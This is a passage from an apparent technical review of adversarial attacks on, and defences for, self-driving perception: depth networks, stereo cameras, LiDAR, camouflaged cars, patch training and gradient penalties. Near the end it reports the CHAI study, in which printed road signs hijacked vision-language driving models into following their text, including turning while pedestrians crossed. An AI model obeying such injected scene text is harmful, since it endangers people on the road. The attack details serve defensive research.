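With a tenth of the object's area perturbed, the average depth error fell from 6.08 metres to 0.25. A comparison model that learned from depth labels had an error of 1.18 metres. Cheng and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, whereas their version of contrastive learning reduced it substantially. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to black-box attacks, other objects, indoor scenes and a newer depth network.

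This training matches the threat better than training with a whole-image budget would, since its perturbations resemble the patches an outsider could use. But the pasted object is always a flat board, and the training attack only makes it look farther away, which is the more dangerous direction for a following car. It is therefore unclear how well the protection carries over to curved surfaces, or to patterns that make an object look closer.

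### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A stereo camera measures distance using images from two lenses. For each small area of one image, the software finds the best match in the other, and the shift between them gives the distance through the formula above. An area within a repeating pattern has several good matches. Suppose the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, the focal length is again 1,000 pixels and an obstacle is 10 metres away, so the true shift is 12 pixels. If the pattern repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match about equally well, which would give distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

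Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of a real obstacle, without gradients or any other adversarial machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which can influence which match the software chooses. The weakness affected two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, obstacles appeared up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a road test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system.

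Training against gradient-based perturbations may not help here. It makes a network's output stable under the changes that the training attack produces, but a surface covered in stripes is more than a slight alteration of a training image. Stability also does not ensure a correct answer when the two images fit more than one distance, because a network could give the same wrong answer for every small change to the striped scene. The two standard algorithms have no trained weights, so adversarial training does not apply to them.

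Even the loss that Cheng's team used can barely penalise some depth errors on striped objects. If an error in the predicted depth shifts the match by exactly one repeat of the pattern, the program rebuilds the frame from identical stripes, and the loss rises noticeably only at the object's edges.

Training on striped objects with known distances might teach a network to rely on an object's outline or size. The results of Bhupathiraju et al. do not rule this out.

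University of Florida researchers found existing defences ineffective and instead addressed the cause of the error, with a method that uses similarity scores to detect ambiguous matches and suppress false distances. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes this as an alternative to training on more examples of problem patterns. It adds that ordinary striped objects such as fences can cause the same error with no attacker involved.

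### LiDAR detectors

An attacker can move the points in a LiDAR scan, remove them or add false ones, for example by firing a laser at the sensor. Adversarial training applies directly to moved points. The program shifts each point within a small distance limit to raise the detector's loss, then trains the detector on the shifted cloud. Added and removed points are harder to handle because a point is either there or not, and a gradient describes only gradual changes.

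Many detectors also sort the points into grid cells before the network processes them. A tiny movement can push a point into the next cell and change the input abruptly, but the gradient does not reflect this jump. A gradient attack may therefore miss damaging changes during both training and testing.

Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, note that point clouds are harder to attack than images, but attacks are becoming more common and more sophisticated. They conclude that existing defences, which also include cleaning the point cloud first, often fall short. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, list earlier work that applied adversarial training to LiDAR detectors, multi-sensor systems and cars that share their perception.

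### Bird's-eye-view models and a camouflaged car

Bird's-eye-view models combine images from several cameras around the car into one set of features laid out like a map seen from above. Other parts of the network use this map to draw 3D boxes or label the road. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacked such models by changing a vehicle's entire paintwork. They optimised the pattern in CARLA against one model, BEVFormer-base, to minimise the vehicle's trace in the map features.

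They then tried adversarial training, fine-tuning each model on 500 samples of the camouflaged car rendered with different camera set-ups from those in the test. The table gives average precision for the detectors and IoU for the segmentation models, both from 0 to 1.

| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
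| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot (segmentation) | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |
| Cross View Transformer (segmentation) | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 |

BEVFormer-base recovered almost completely, but the fine-tuned models were tested only on the camouflage they had trained on, seen from new camera positions. Standard adversarial training generates a new attack after every weight update. This attack stayed fixed, so a model could succeed by learning that cars can have this particular pattern.

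The result shows that a developer who obtains a camouflage pattern can teach a model to recognise it from other viewpoints, but not that the model would resist a new pattern optimised against its new weights. Testing this would have been feasible, since optimising the original pattern took about 20 hours on a single GPU. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned model could optimise a new pattern in the same way.

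Some of the recovery may come from extra training on simulated scenes and the same vehicle, rather than from exposure to camouflage. Lyu and colleagues had already adapted the models to the simulator with a short round of training on 500 ordinary samples, because models trained on real images did poorly there. Lift-Splat-Shoot scored higher on the camouflaged car after fine-tuning than it had on the normal one, which suggests that the extra training had a general benefit. Fine-tuning a second set of models on 500 more images of the normally painted car would separate the two effects. Lyu and colleagues also give no score on normal cars after fine-tuning, so any loss of performance on clean inputs is unknown.

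The smaller BEVFormer models recovered much less. BEVFormer-small regained 44% of what it had lost and BEVFormer-tiny 26%, even though they were tested on the same pattern they had trained on.

### Perturbing every module of an end-to-end model

Many end-to-end models still contain separate modules. UniAD has five, for tracking, mapping, predicting motion, predicting which areas other road users will occupy, and planning. VAD represents the scene with vectors and divides tasks less sharply between modules. Zhang and colleagues developed module-wise adaptive adversarial training (MA²T) for both models.

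MA²T perturbs the camera images and also the features that pass from one module to the next. For UniAD, the program takes five PGD steps that adjust all five perturbations to solve

maximise L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan over δ₁, …, δ₅, each within its own limit

The perturbation limit is 0.8 for the images and 0.1 for the features. Perturbing the features during training prepares each module for errors from the modules before it, although no outsider could alter the features directly. In experiments that left out one perturbation at a time, planning worsened most without the one between tracking and motion prediction.

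The training loss gives each module a weight, which the program updates every 100 batches:

W ← 0.2 · W + 0.8 · α

Here α is larger for modules whose loss has fallen more slowly than the others'. If the mapping loss drops from 2.0 to 1.6 while the planning loss drops only from 1.0 to 0.95, the planning module gets a larger α. Without this adjustment, UniAD's planning error under PGD was 1.31 metres instead of 1.23. Zhang's team fine-tuned an already trained UniAD for three epochs, at one day per epoch, and further epochs brought little improvement.

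They tested both models on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from six cameras. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the correct one over the next three seconds. The attacks perturb the images with a budget of 0.2, which is not on the scale out of 255 used for image classifiers.

| Planning error (m) | UniAD, undefended | UniAD, PGD training | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, undefended | VAD, PGD training | VAD, MA²T |
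|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, MA²T clearly beats PGD training on clean images and under the stronger attacks. Compared with the undefended model, it adds 0.20 metres of error on clean images and removes 0.77 metres under AutoAttack. The trade-off is poor for VAD, where MA²T adds 0.35 metres on clean images and removes only 0.11 metres under AutoAttack. VAD with ordinary PGD training does worse than the undefended model in every row of the table.

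VAD's results also cast doubt on the test. The MA²T version had a smaller error under PGD (0.89 metres) than on clean images (1.08). An attack can always leave the image unchanged, so one that searched properly for the largest planning error would never produce a smaller error than the clean images do. Five steps may have been too few, or the attack may have raised the losses of other modules without increasing the planning error. The clean figure could also be wrong, since the same model's error was only 0.72 and 0.73 metres under two of the three transferred attacks. On the undefended VAD, five-step PGD did slightly less damage than single-step FGSM, which also suggests that the PGD attack was weak.

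Zhang and colleagues did run adaptive attacks, which perturbed the features inside the network as well as the images. The most damaging one chose every perturbation to increase the planning loss. Under that attack, MA²T reduced UniAD's planning error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6 metres to 2.5. That is a large improvement, but a path 2.5 metres off can still put a car in the next lane. These attacks used five steps too, so attacks with more steps might do more damage.

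In the last test, which was closed-loop, the model drove a simulated car in CARLA, so its decisions determined what the cameras recorded next. A black-box attack added the same noise pattern to every frame. It lowered UniAD's driving score only from 39.42 to 37.91, and UniAD trained with MA²T scored 38.86 under attack. VAD fell much further, from 37.72 to 25.64, and completed none of its emergency-braking tasks. With MA²T it scored 35.39 according to the results table but 26.87 according to the text, so the training recovered either about 10 of the 12 lost points or about 1. The team did not report how the hardened models drove without the attack.

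## Training against patches, and attacks outside the training set

Most of the training described so far makes networks robust to faint changes spread over the whole image, but a roadside attacker is more likely to use a patch. Robustness to faint changes transfers only weakly to patches. Training on patches works better, but the network can end up robust to few patches other than those it trained on.

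### Two sets of allowed changes

A whole-image attack with budget ε can choose any image in the set

x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A patch attack chooses from a different set, which Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write with a mask:

x + M·δ, where M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere

Inside the patch, δ can take any value that keeps the pixel between 0 and 255. A 7 × 7 patch on a 32 × 32 image can turn any of its 49 pixels from black to white, but it leaves the other 975 unchanged. Noise at 8/255 can change all 1,024 pixels, but none by more than 8 steps. The two sets share only very weak attacks, which change pixels only inside the patch and by at most 8 steps, so a low worst-case loss over one set guarantees almost nothing about the loss over the other.

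In the linear example from the first section, the absolute weights of the 10,000 pixels added up to 10, so noise at 8/255 lowered the score by ε times that total, or 0.31. Now let a patch cover 500 mid-grey pixels, each of which can move by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The damage depends on how much of the total weight lies under the patch:

- If the weight is spread evenly, the patch covers 0.5 of it and lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
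- If half the weight lies under the patch, the score falls by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The noise attack does the same damage in both cases, so noise training reduces the total weight but does not favour spreading it out. An attacker who can choose the patch's position will put it where the weight is concentrated. A deep network that relies on one small part of a sign has a similar weakness.

Raising ε until the noise set includes every patch does not work. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, and no network could then give the right answer. Training fails at much smaller budgets too, and when Wu and colleagues raised the budget to 32/255, the network misclassified more than 90% of unaltered stop signs.

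### Occlusion-based training for road signs

Wu and colleagues tested noise training as a defence against stickers, using small cropped images of 16 kinds of US road sign. They digitally applied the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues to 40 stop signs. They raised the noise-trained network's budget in stages to 16/255 because training at that level from the start made no progress.

Their alternative trains on the worst rectangle that could cover part of the sign. For each training image, the program does the following:

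1. It slides a grey 7 × 7 square over the image, two pixels at a time, and finds the position with the highest loss.
2. It fixes the square there and runs 30 PGD steps inside it, with changes of up to half the full brightness range.
3. It updates the weights on the attacked image.

Finding the position first avoids the need to run PGD at each of up to 256 positions. A faster version uses the gradient on the clean image to shortlist ten positions and tries the grey square only at those.

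| Accuracy (%) | All signs, clean | Stop signs, clean | Stickers, 10 attack steps | Stickers, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7 | 100 | 42.5 | 25 |
| Noise training, 16/255 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Occlusion training, full search | 92.5 | 100 | 92 | 90.5 |
| Occlusion training, shortlist | 95.8 | 100 | 85 | 84 |

The noise-trained network was robust to noise. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, it classified 86.8% of all signs correctly, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary network. But stickers do not resemble that noise, and against them it gained only 17.5 points, or seven signs out of 40.

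The occlusion-trained network did far better, even though it had trained on a single square and the test stickers were several small rectangles in fixed places. Presumably it had learned to use several parts of the sign, so covering one was not enough to cause an error. Occlusion training lowered clean accuracy over all signs by 3 to 6 points. The exact scores are uncertain because the test set had only 40 signs and the results depended on the shape of the training rectangle. Training with a 10 × 5 rectangle gave 82.5% instead of 90.5%.

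Noise training did better in a second test, which used a patch designed to make any sign look like one chosen class. With 10% of the image covered, accuracy was 58.6% for the ordinary network, 70.2% for the noise-trained one and 88.4% for the occlusion-trained one. But in face recognition, with a patch over 5% of the image, noise training lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 48.3%, so a developer cannot count on it for even a small benefit against patches.

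Wu and colleagues regard their digital scores as a lower bound on the scores against real stickers, which also have to work from many viewpoints. That is reasonable for the sign classifier they tested, but it may not hold for a detector.

### Why a fixed set of patches invites overfitting

Occlusion training computes a new patch for every image. A real patch has to work in frame after frame, so Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, trained against universal patches, single patterns that mislead a network on many different images. Their objective is

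minimise over θ: max over ξ of E[ L(θ, F(x, ξ, r), y) ]

where F pastes the patch ξ into image x, with r setting its random position. In Mądry and colleagues' objective the maximum is inside the average, and the attacker gets a new perturbation for each image. Here it is outside, so one patch has to do well on average. That makes the attacker weaker but the training harder. Finding a strong universal patch took 2,500 to 4,000 steps in Metzen and colleagues' tests, and the best patch changes whenever the weights do.

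Computing a set of patches once and training on those is a shortcut that lets the network reach a low loss by learning to recognise and ignore those particular patterns. Nothing in the training pushes down the loss on any other pattern, and there are a great many others, since even a 24 × 24 colour patch has 1,728 values that an attacker can set freely. Fine-tuning on one car camouflage, described in the previous section, had the same weakness.

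Training against a slowly changing patch also leaves a network vulnerable to attacks that start differently. An earlier method, universal adversarial training (UAT), keeps one patch and updates it one step per batch. Metzen and colleagues tested it on small photographs in 200 classes, with a patch covering 14% of the image. The network had 41% accuracy when the attack started from random noise, as the training patch had, but 9% when the attack started from a piece of a real photograph.

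### A changing pool of patches

Metzen and colleagues' own method, meta adversarial training (MAT), keeps a pool of patches and improves them while the network trains. They used 1,000 patches for the photographs and 10 for traffic lights. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The program draws a training image and picks a patch from the pool, either at random or as the most damaging of a few random candidates.
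2. It improves the patch with a few gradient steps against the current network, three for traffic lights and five for photographs.
3. It trains the network on the image with the improved patch.
4. It moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one and returns it to the pool. If a pixel was 100 and the attack raised it to 120, the pool keeps 105.

Each attack needs only a few steps because the stored patches start it close to a strong solution. To keep the pool varied, the program gives each patch its own step size and, for the photographs, a wrong class as its target. Training on the photographs took about two days on one graphics processor, close to the time needed for ordinary adversarial training. MAT's extra work accounted for one hour of this. Training without any attack took 11 hours.

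On the photographs, MAT kept 53% accuracy under the worst of four kinds of attack, compared with 9% for UAT and 2% for ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 59%, slightly above the 55% of ordinary training, so patch training does not always reduce clean accuracy. When the pool of patches began as random noise instead of pieces of training images, MAT's accuracy under the worst attack fell to 23%.

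The driving test used the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset and a YOLOv3 detector. The patch measured 64 × 64 pixels, less than half a percent of the frame, and never covered a traffic light. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, counting a box as correct at an overlap of only 0.1. The smooth patches came from an attack that filters out fine detail.

| Training | Clean | Attack from random noise | Attack with smooth patches | Worst attack |
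|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MAT, one patch and one step | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| MAT, ten patches starting as noise | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| MAT, ten patches starting as image pieces | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Testing with only the attack from random noise would have made all four trained detectors look almost perfectly robust. The smooth patches revealed differences between them, mainly by making detectors report traffic lights that were not there. Hiding real lights was much harder. The patch lowered the ordinary detector's recall from 0.47 to 0.37, and every trained detector kept at least 0.42.

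Metzen and colleagues also checked for gradient masking on the photographs, using a random-search attack that needs no gradients. MAT had 56.9% accuracy under it, more than under the gradient attacks, so its gradients were evidently still useful to an attacker. More worryingly, UAT had 41% accuracy under the gradient attack from random noise but 26.7% under the random search. A search without gradients should not normally beat one that uses them, so the 41% probably reflects misleading gradients.

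### Stop-sign training tested on other objects

*AdROD* proposes a randomised ensemble of detectors as its defence, and also tests how well patch training generalises to other attacks. Its baselines include a small YOLO detector adversarially trained on patches attached to stop signs. The table gives the success rates of ten patch attacks on this detector and on the undefended one, so lower is better.

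| Object | Attack | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 0.701 | 0.153 |
| Stop sign | FTE | 0.851 | 0.187 |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 0.728 | 0.190 |
| Stop sign | SysAdv, smooth texture | 0.375 | 0.093 |
| Person | Rectangular patch | 0.685 | 0.676 |
| Person | Square patch | 0.587 | 0.646 |
| Traffic light | Small patch | 0.443 | 0.234 |
| Traffic light | Wide patch | 0.729 | 0.483 |
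| Car | Fixed position | 0.913 | 0.614 |
| Car | Free position | 0.868 | 0.504 |

Training removed about three-quarters of the successful attacks on stop signs. It removed between a third and a half of those on traffic lights and cars, but more than half of the attacked cars were still undetected or wrongly detected. It did not help with people, and one attack on them became slightly more successful. Clean AP50 on COCO fell from 0.562 to 0.539, a small loss compared with those from noise training.

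These patches were optimised on the undefended detector, so the right-hand column shows transfer attacks. Retraining alone can weaken such attacks by changing the weights, as the distance-estimation results in the previous section suggested. The person attacks are some evidence against that explanation here, because the same retraining did not weaken them. Still, an attacker who optimised a patch on the stop-sign-trained detector would probably succeed more than 19% of the time. *AdROD* ran adaptive attacks of this kind only on its own defence.

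It also tested semi-transparent overlays that cover the whole sign. An overlay with opacity η replaces each pixel x with

(1 − η)·x + η·p

where p is the overlay's pixel. At η = 0.3 a pixel can change by up to 76 of its 255 steps. Such an overlay fits neither of the earlier sets, since it covers far more of the sign than a patch and is far stronger than noise at 8/255. Up to that opacity, the detector trained on stop-sign patches did worse than the randomised ensemble, although it was highly effective against solid patches on the same signs. With stronger overlays, every detector suffered.

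Adding overlays and patched pedestrians to the training set would probably help against both, but developers would have to anticipate each new combination of object and pattern.

### Do vision-language models avoid the problem?

In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) propose a different solution, vision-language models, which take an image and a text question and answer in words. They fine-tuned six of these models to name traffic signs, to choose between steering left, right and straight ahead, and to locate cars. The last two tasks used images from the CARLA simulator. They did not train any of the models on the three attacks used in the test, which were shadows on signs, a dirty-looking patch on the road and camouflage on vehicles.

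The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The last two columns cover the six models when fine-tuned separately for each task.

| Task and attack | Conventional networks | Vision-language models, average | Vision-language models, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, shadow | 39 and 73 | 12.7 | 8.6–15.8 |
| Steering, road patch | 40 | 7.8 | 0.3–14.3 |
| Cars, camouflage | 33–35 | 5.4 | 0.1–7.1 |

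The difference is large, though the overall average comes to 8.7 points rather than the "under 8%" in the abstract. Adversarial training compared badly, raising one conventional network's accuracy on shadowed signs from 23% to 60% but lowering its accuracy on clean signs from 96% to 68%.

The three attacks that MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested on vision-language models come from earlier work aimed at conventional networks, and the study reports no attack optimised against the vision-language models themselves. The results therefore show that these attacks transfer poorly to a very different kind of model. They do not establish the study's broader conclusion that vision-language models are inherently more robust to unseen attacks. RobustDet also looked strong until Li and colleagues attacked it properly.

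The image encoders in these models are generally vision transformers, which patches can fool. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a patch attack to four of these transformers, which then missed people in 40% to 99.97% of images, depending largely on how each had been pre-trained. The patches were large, at 30% to 60% of the image size, and the task was not driving, so the rates are weak evidence about a sticker on a road sign.

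Vision-language models can also treat printed text in the scene as a command, a weakness that a conventional sign classifier lacks. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed this in *CHAI*, testing four systems: a drone choosing where to land, a drone tracking objects, the driving model DriveLM and a real robotic vehicle. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM and more than 87% of physical tests on the robotic vehicle. In one example, DriveLM normally braked for pedestrians, but with a misleading sign in view it chose to turn while they were crossing.

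The models often still recognised the pedestrians or obstacles and read the sign correctly, but they wrongly followed its instructions. Adversarial training as described so far does not address this error. MohajerAnsari and colleagues list reading text on signs as an advantage of vision-language models, and a car does need to follow some printed text, such as a speed limit. Burbano and colleagues call for defences beyond traditional adversarial robustness. According to The Decoder, they propose filters that check text in the image before the system responds, better alignment so that models do not treat arbitrary text as instructions, and authentication of text commands.

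The two studies are compatible because they tested different models on different attacks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' models answered fixed questions, often with a short list of possible answers. A printed command may therefore influence them less than it influences DriveLM's open-ended reasoning, though neither study tested this.

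## Regularisation and hardened architectures

Adversarial training searches for damaging perturbations at every weight update. Regularisation replaces most of this search with a penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows when the network's output changes quickly with its input. Penalties usually need less computation than PGD training, but most of them constrain the network only at or near the training image. Other defences change the architecture, for example by smoothing the functions inside the network or by combining several views of an object. Some reported gains in robustness, including much of the benefit of training on several tasks at once, disappeared under stronger attacks.

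### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget ε. For a small perturbation, the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε · sign(gᵢ), which adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so

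max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Suppose an image has three pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, with a loss of 0.50 and gradients of 4, −3 and 1, whose absolute values sum to 8. If each pixel can change by at most ε = 8/255, or 0.031, the worst loss is about 0.50 + 0.031 × 8 = 0.75. FGSM computes exactly the perturbation that causes this loss. To first order, then, single-step adversarial training and a penalty on the sum of absolute gradients reduce the same quantity. If the budget instead limits the l2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), the same argument gives a penalty on the l2 norm of the gradients.

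Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested this approximation on real networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They found that networks trained with a gradient penalty also resisted iterative attacks, and that PGD training gave very similar results to single-step training. Vulnerability closely followed the average sum of absolute gradients. They concluded that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect, which is plausible when the perturbation budget ε is small but less so as ε grows.

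### Penalties on the slope at the training image

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, add the squared gradients to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L(x) + λ · (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the gradients penalises a few steep ones more than many shallow ones. For example, gradients of 4, −3 and 1 give a penalty of 26, while eight gradients of 1 give a penalty of 8, although the first-order damage under a per-pixel budget is the same for both sets. The choice of norm made little difference in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

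Input-gradient regularisation goes back to Drucker and Le Cun, who called it double backpropagation in 1992. One backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a second computes how the weights affect that gradient. Seven-step PGD training needs eight backward passes instead of two.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that input gradient regularization works on ImageNet, rivals adversarial training in a fraction of the time and does not obfuscate gradients. It also derives a bound on the smallest perturbation that could fool the network on a given image, but acknowledges that the bound is only a heuristic in practice. Its comparison with adversarial training does not include AutoAttack, which appeared a year later and became the standard test.

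A network can also reduce its loss gradient without becoming more robust. With two classes, let s be the lead of the correct class's raw score over the other's, and p the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Each unit by which s falls raises the loss by about 1 − p. If training multiplies all the raw scores by 5, a lead of 2 becomes a lead of 10, and the gradient of the loss becomes about 500 times smaller. Every image keeps its label, however, and an attacker needs exactly the same perturbation as before to change it. (Defensive distillation, covered in the next section, shrinks gradients in a similar way.)

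A Jacobian penalty limits the slopes of all the outputs instead of the slope of the loss. The Jacobian is a table of these slopes, with one row for each output and one column for each pixel value. If the penalty applies to the raw scores, multiplying them by 5 makes every slope five times larger, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by scaling up its scores. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) penalises the absolute slopes of each output at the training image and at an adversarial example made from it, but does not penalise the slopes between these two points.

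Computing an exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, so a CIFAR-10 classifier needs ten passes, while a segmentation network with 19 classes and 100,000 pixels needs nearly two million. Developers can instead estimate the penalty from random combinations of the outputs, which takes fewer passes but adds noise.

### A small gradient beside a steep rise

Suppose an attacker can only brighten one pixel, by up to 8 steps out of 255. Here are two invented loss curves for an image with two possible labels, where t is the number of steps:

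steady: L(t) = 0.1 + 0.05t

sudden: L(t) = 0.1 + 2/(1 + e^(10 − 2t))

| Steps t | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Slope of steady loss | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sudden loss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.10 | 1.86 | 2.10 |
| Slope of sudden loss | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means that the network's label is wrong. The steady curve never reaches 0.69, but the sudden curve passes it between the fourth and fifth steps. At t = 0, however, the steady curve's slope is more than 200 times the sudden curve's. The first-order formula correctly gives a worst loss of 0.50 for the steady curve, but it gives 0.10 for the sudden curve when the true value is 2.10. A gradient penalty would therefore favour the network with the sudden curve, even though an attacker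 can fool it.

Single-step adversarial training would catch this error because it measures the loss at t = 8, but it can miss a loss that peaks halfway and then falls. Real networks can fail this way too, as Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network did under PGD.

### Curvature, local linearity and Lipschitz limits

One remedy is to penalise changes in the slope. CURE (curvature regularisation), which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance h away, and penalises the squared size of the difference:

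‖∇L(x + h·z) − ∇L(x)‖²

The direction z follows the sign of the gradient, along which the loss tends to curve strongly. Comparing gradients at two points requires only two gradients, but it can miss a bend between them. On the sudden curve, the slope at t = 0 differs by 1.00 from the slope at t = 5, but by only 0.01 from the slope at t = 8.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) search the whole budget for the point where the straight-line approximation is worst:

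γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − (g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ)| over all δ within ε

They penalise γ and also the size of the linear term, g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, at the point they find. This follows from a simple inequality:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + |g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ| + γ

If γ and the linear term are small across the perturbation budget, no perturbation within it can raise the loss much. But finding γ requires an adversarial search over perturbations, and a gradient search may underestimate it, just as PGD may underestimate the worst loss. The method takes fewer search steps than PGD training because a nearly linear loss is easier to search.

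Both methods gave real robustness on CIFAR-10. In RobustBench's AutoAttack tests at about 8/255, CURE's network had 38.5% robust accuracy and Qin and colleagues' had 52.8%, about the same as TRADES. The networks differ in size, but we would expect this ranking from the two formulas because Qin and colleagues' penalty covers much more of the perturbation budget.

A Lipschitz limit K guarantees that the outputs for any two inputs, even inputs far from the training data, differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) distinguishes between a penalty on the average gradient, which it links to single-step adversarial training, and a penalty on the maximum gradient, which is the Lipschitz term. Its defence against attacks uses only the average-gradient penalty.

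Engineers usually limit K by limiting each layer, since the limits of successive layers multiply. Twenty layers with a limit of 1.1 each give a bound of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Parseval networks are an early example of this method. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) notes that it fails with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features during training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe "deep defense", a penalty based on adversarial perturbations, which reportedly outperformed Parseval regularisation on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

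The guarantee weakens quickly as images get larger. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total change of 1.7, measured as the square root of the summed squares. In a full-colour frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, the total is 78. With K = 1, this could change a detector's raw score by up to 78, which is far too much to rule out an error. The guarantee is more useful for small total changes, but *LipSSD*, the detector with a limited rate of change described earlier, still lost clean accuracy to get it.

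The table compares the penalties, with their values on the two invented curves. The CURE values are before squaring.

| Penalty | What it limits | Where | Steady curve | Sudden curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Slope of the loss | At the training image | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Jacobian | Slope of every output | At the training image, sometimes also at an attacked copy | – | – |
| Curvature (CURE) | Change in the slope | Between the image and one point at distance h | 0 | 1.00 at h = 5, 0.01 at h = 8 |
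| Local linearity | Largest gap from a straight line | Anywhere within ε, if the search finds it | 0 | 1.99 |
| Lipschitz limit | Steepest slope | Everywhere | 0.05 | 1.00 |

### Smooth activations, feature denoising and transformers

A network's architecture affects how abruptly the gradient of its loss can change. Most convolutional networks use the activation function ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch units on or off and suddenly change the gradient. Smooth activations such as softplus and GELU have a slope that changes gradually.

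Xie, Tan and colleagues argued in 2020 that the jumps in ReLU's gradient harm adversarial training in two ways, by weakening the training attack and by making the weight updates less accurate. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with smooth functions raised robust accuracy, measured with many-step PGD attacks, without lowering clean accuracy. PGD is a reasonable test here because it uses the network's gradients, and a smoother network should give the attacker better ones.

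Feature denoising adds blocks that average each feature with similar features elsewhere in the image. Xie, Wu and colleagues proposed it in 2018, after they saw that faint perturbations produce strong noise in a network's internal features. An extra connection carries the original features past the averaging step, so the block does not erase useful detail. They trained the whole network on adversarial examples and attacked it with up to 2,000 PGD steps, computing gradients through the blocks. The blocks still helped, but only by a few points over the same adversarially trained network without them, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training. The attacks also aimed for randomly chosen wrong labels, which is harder for an attacker than causing any error.

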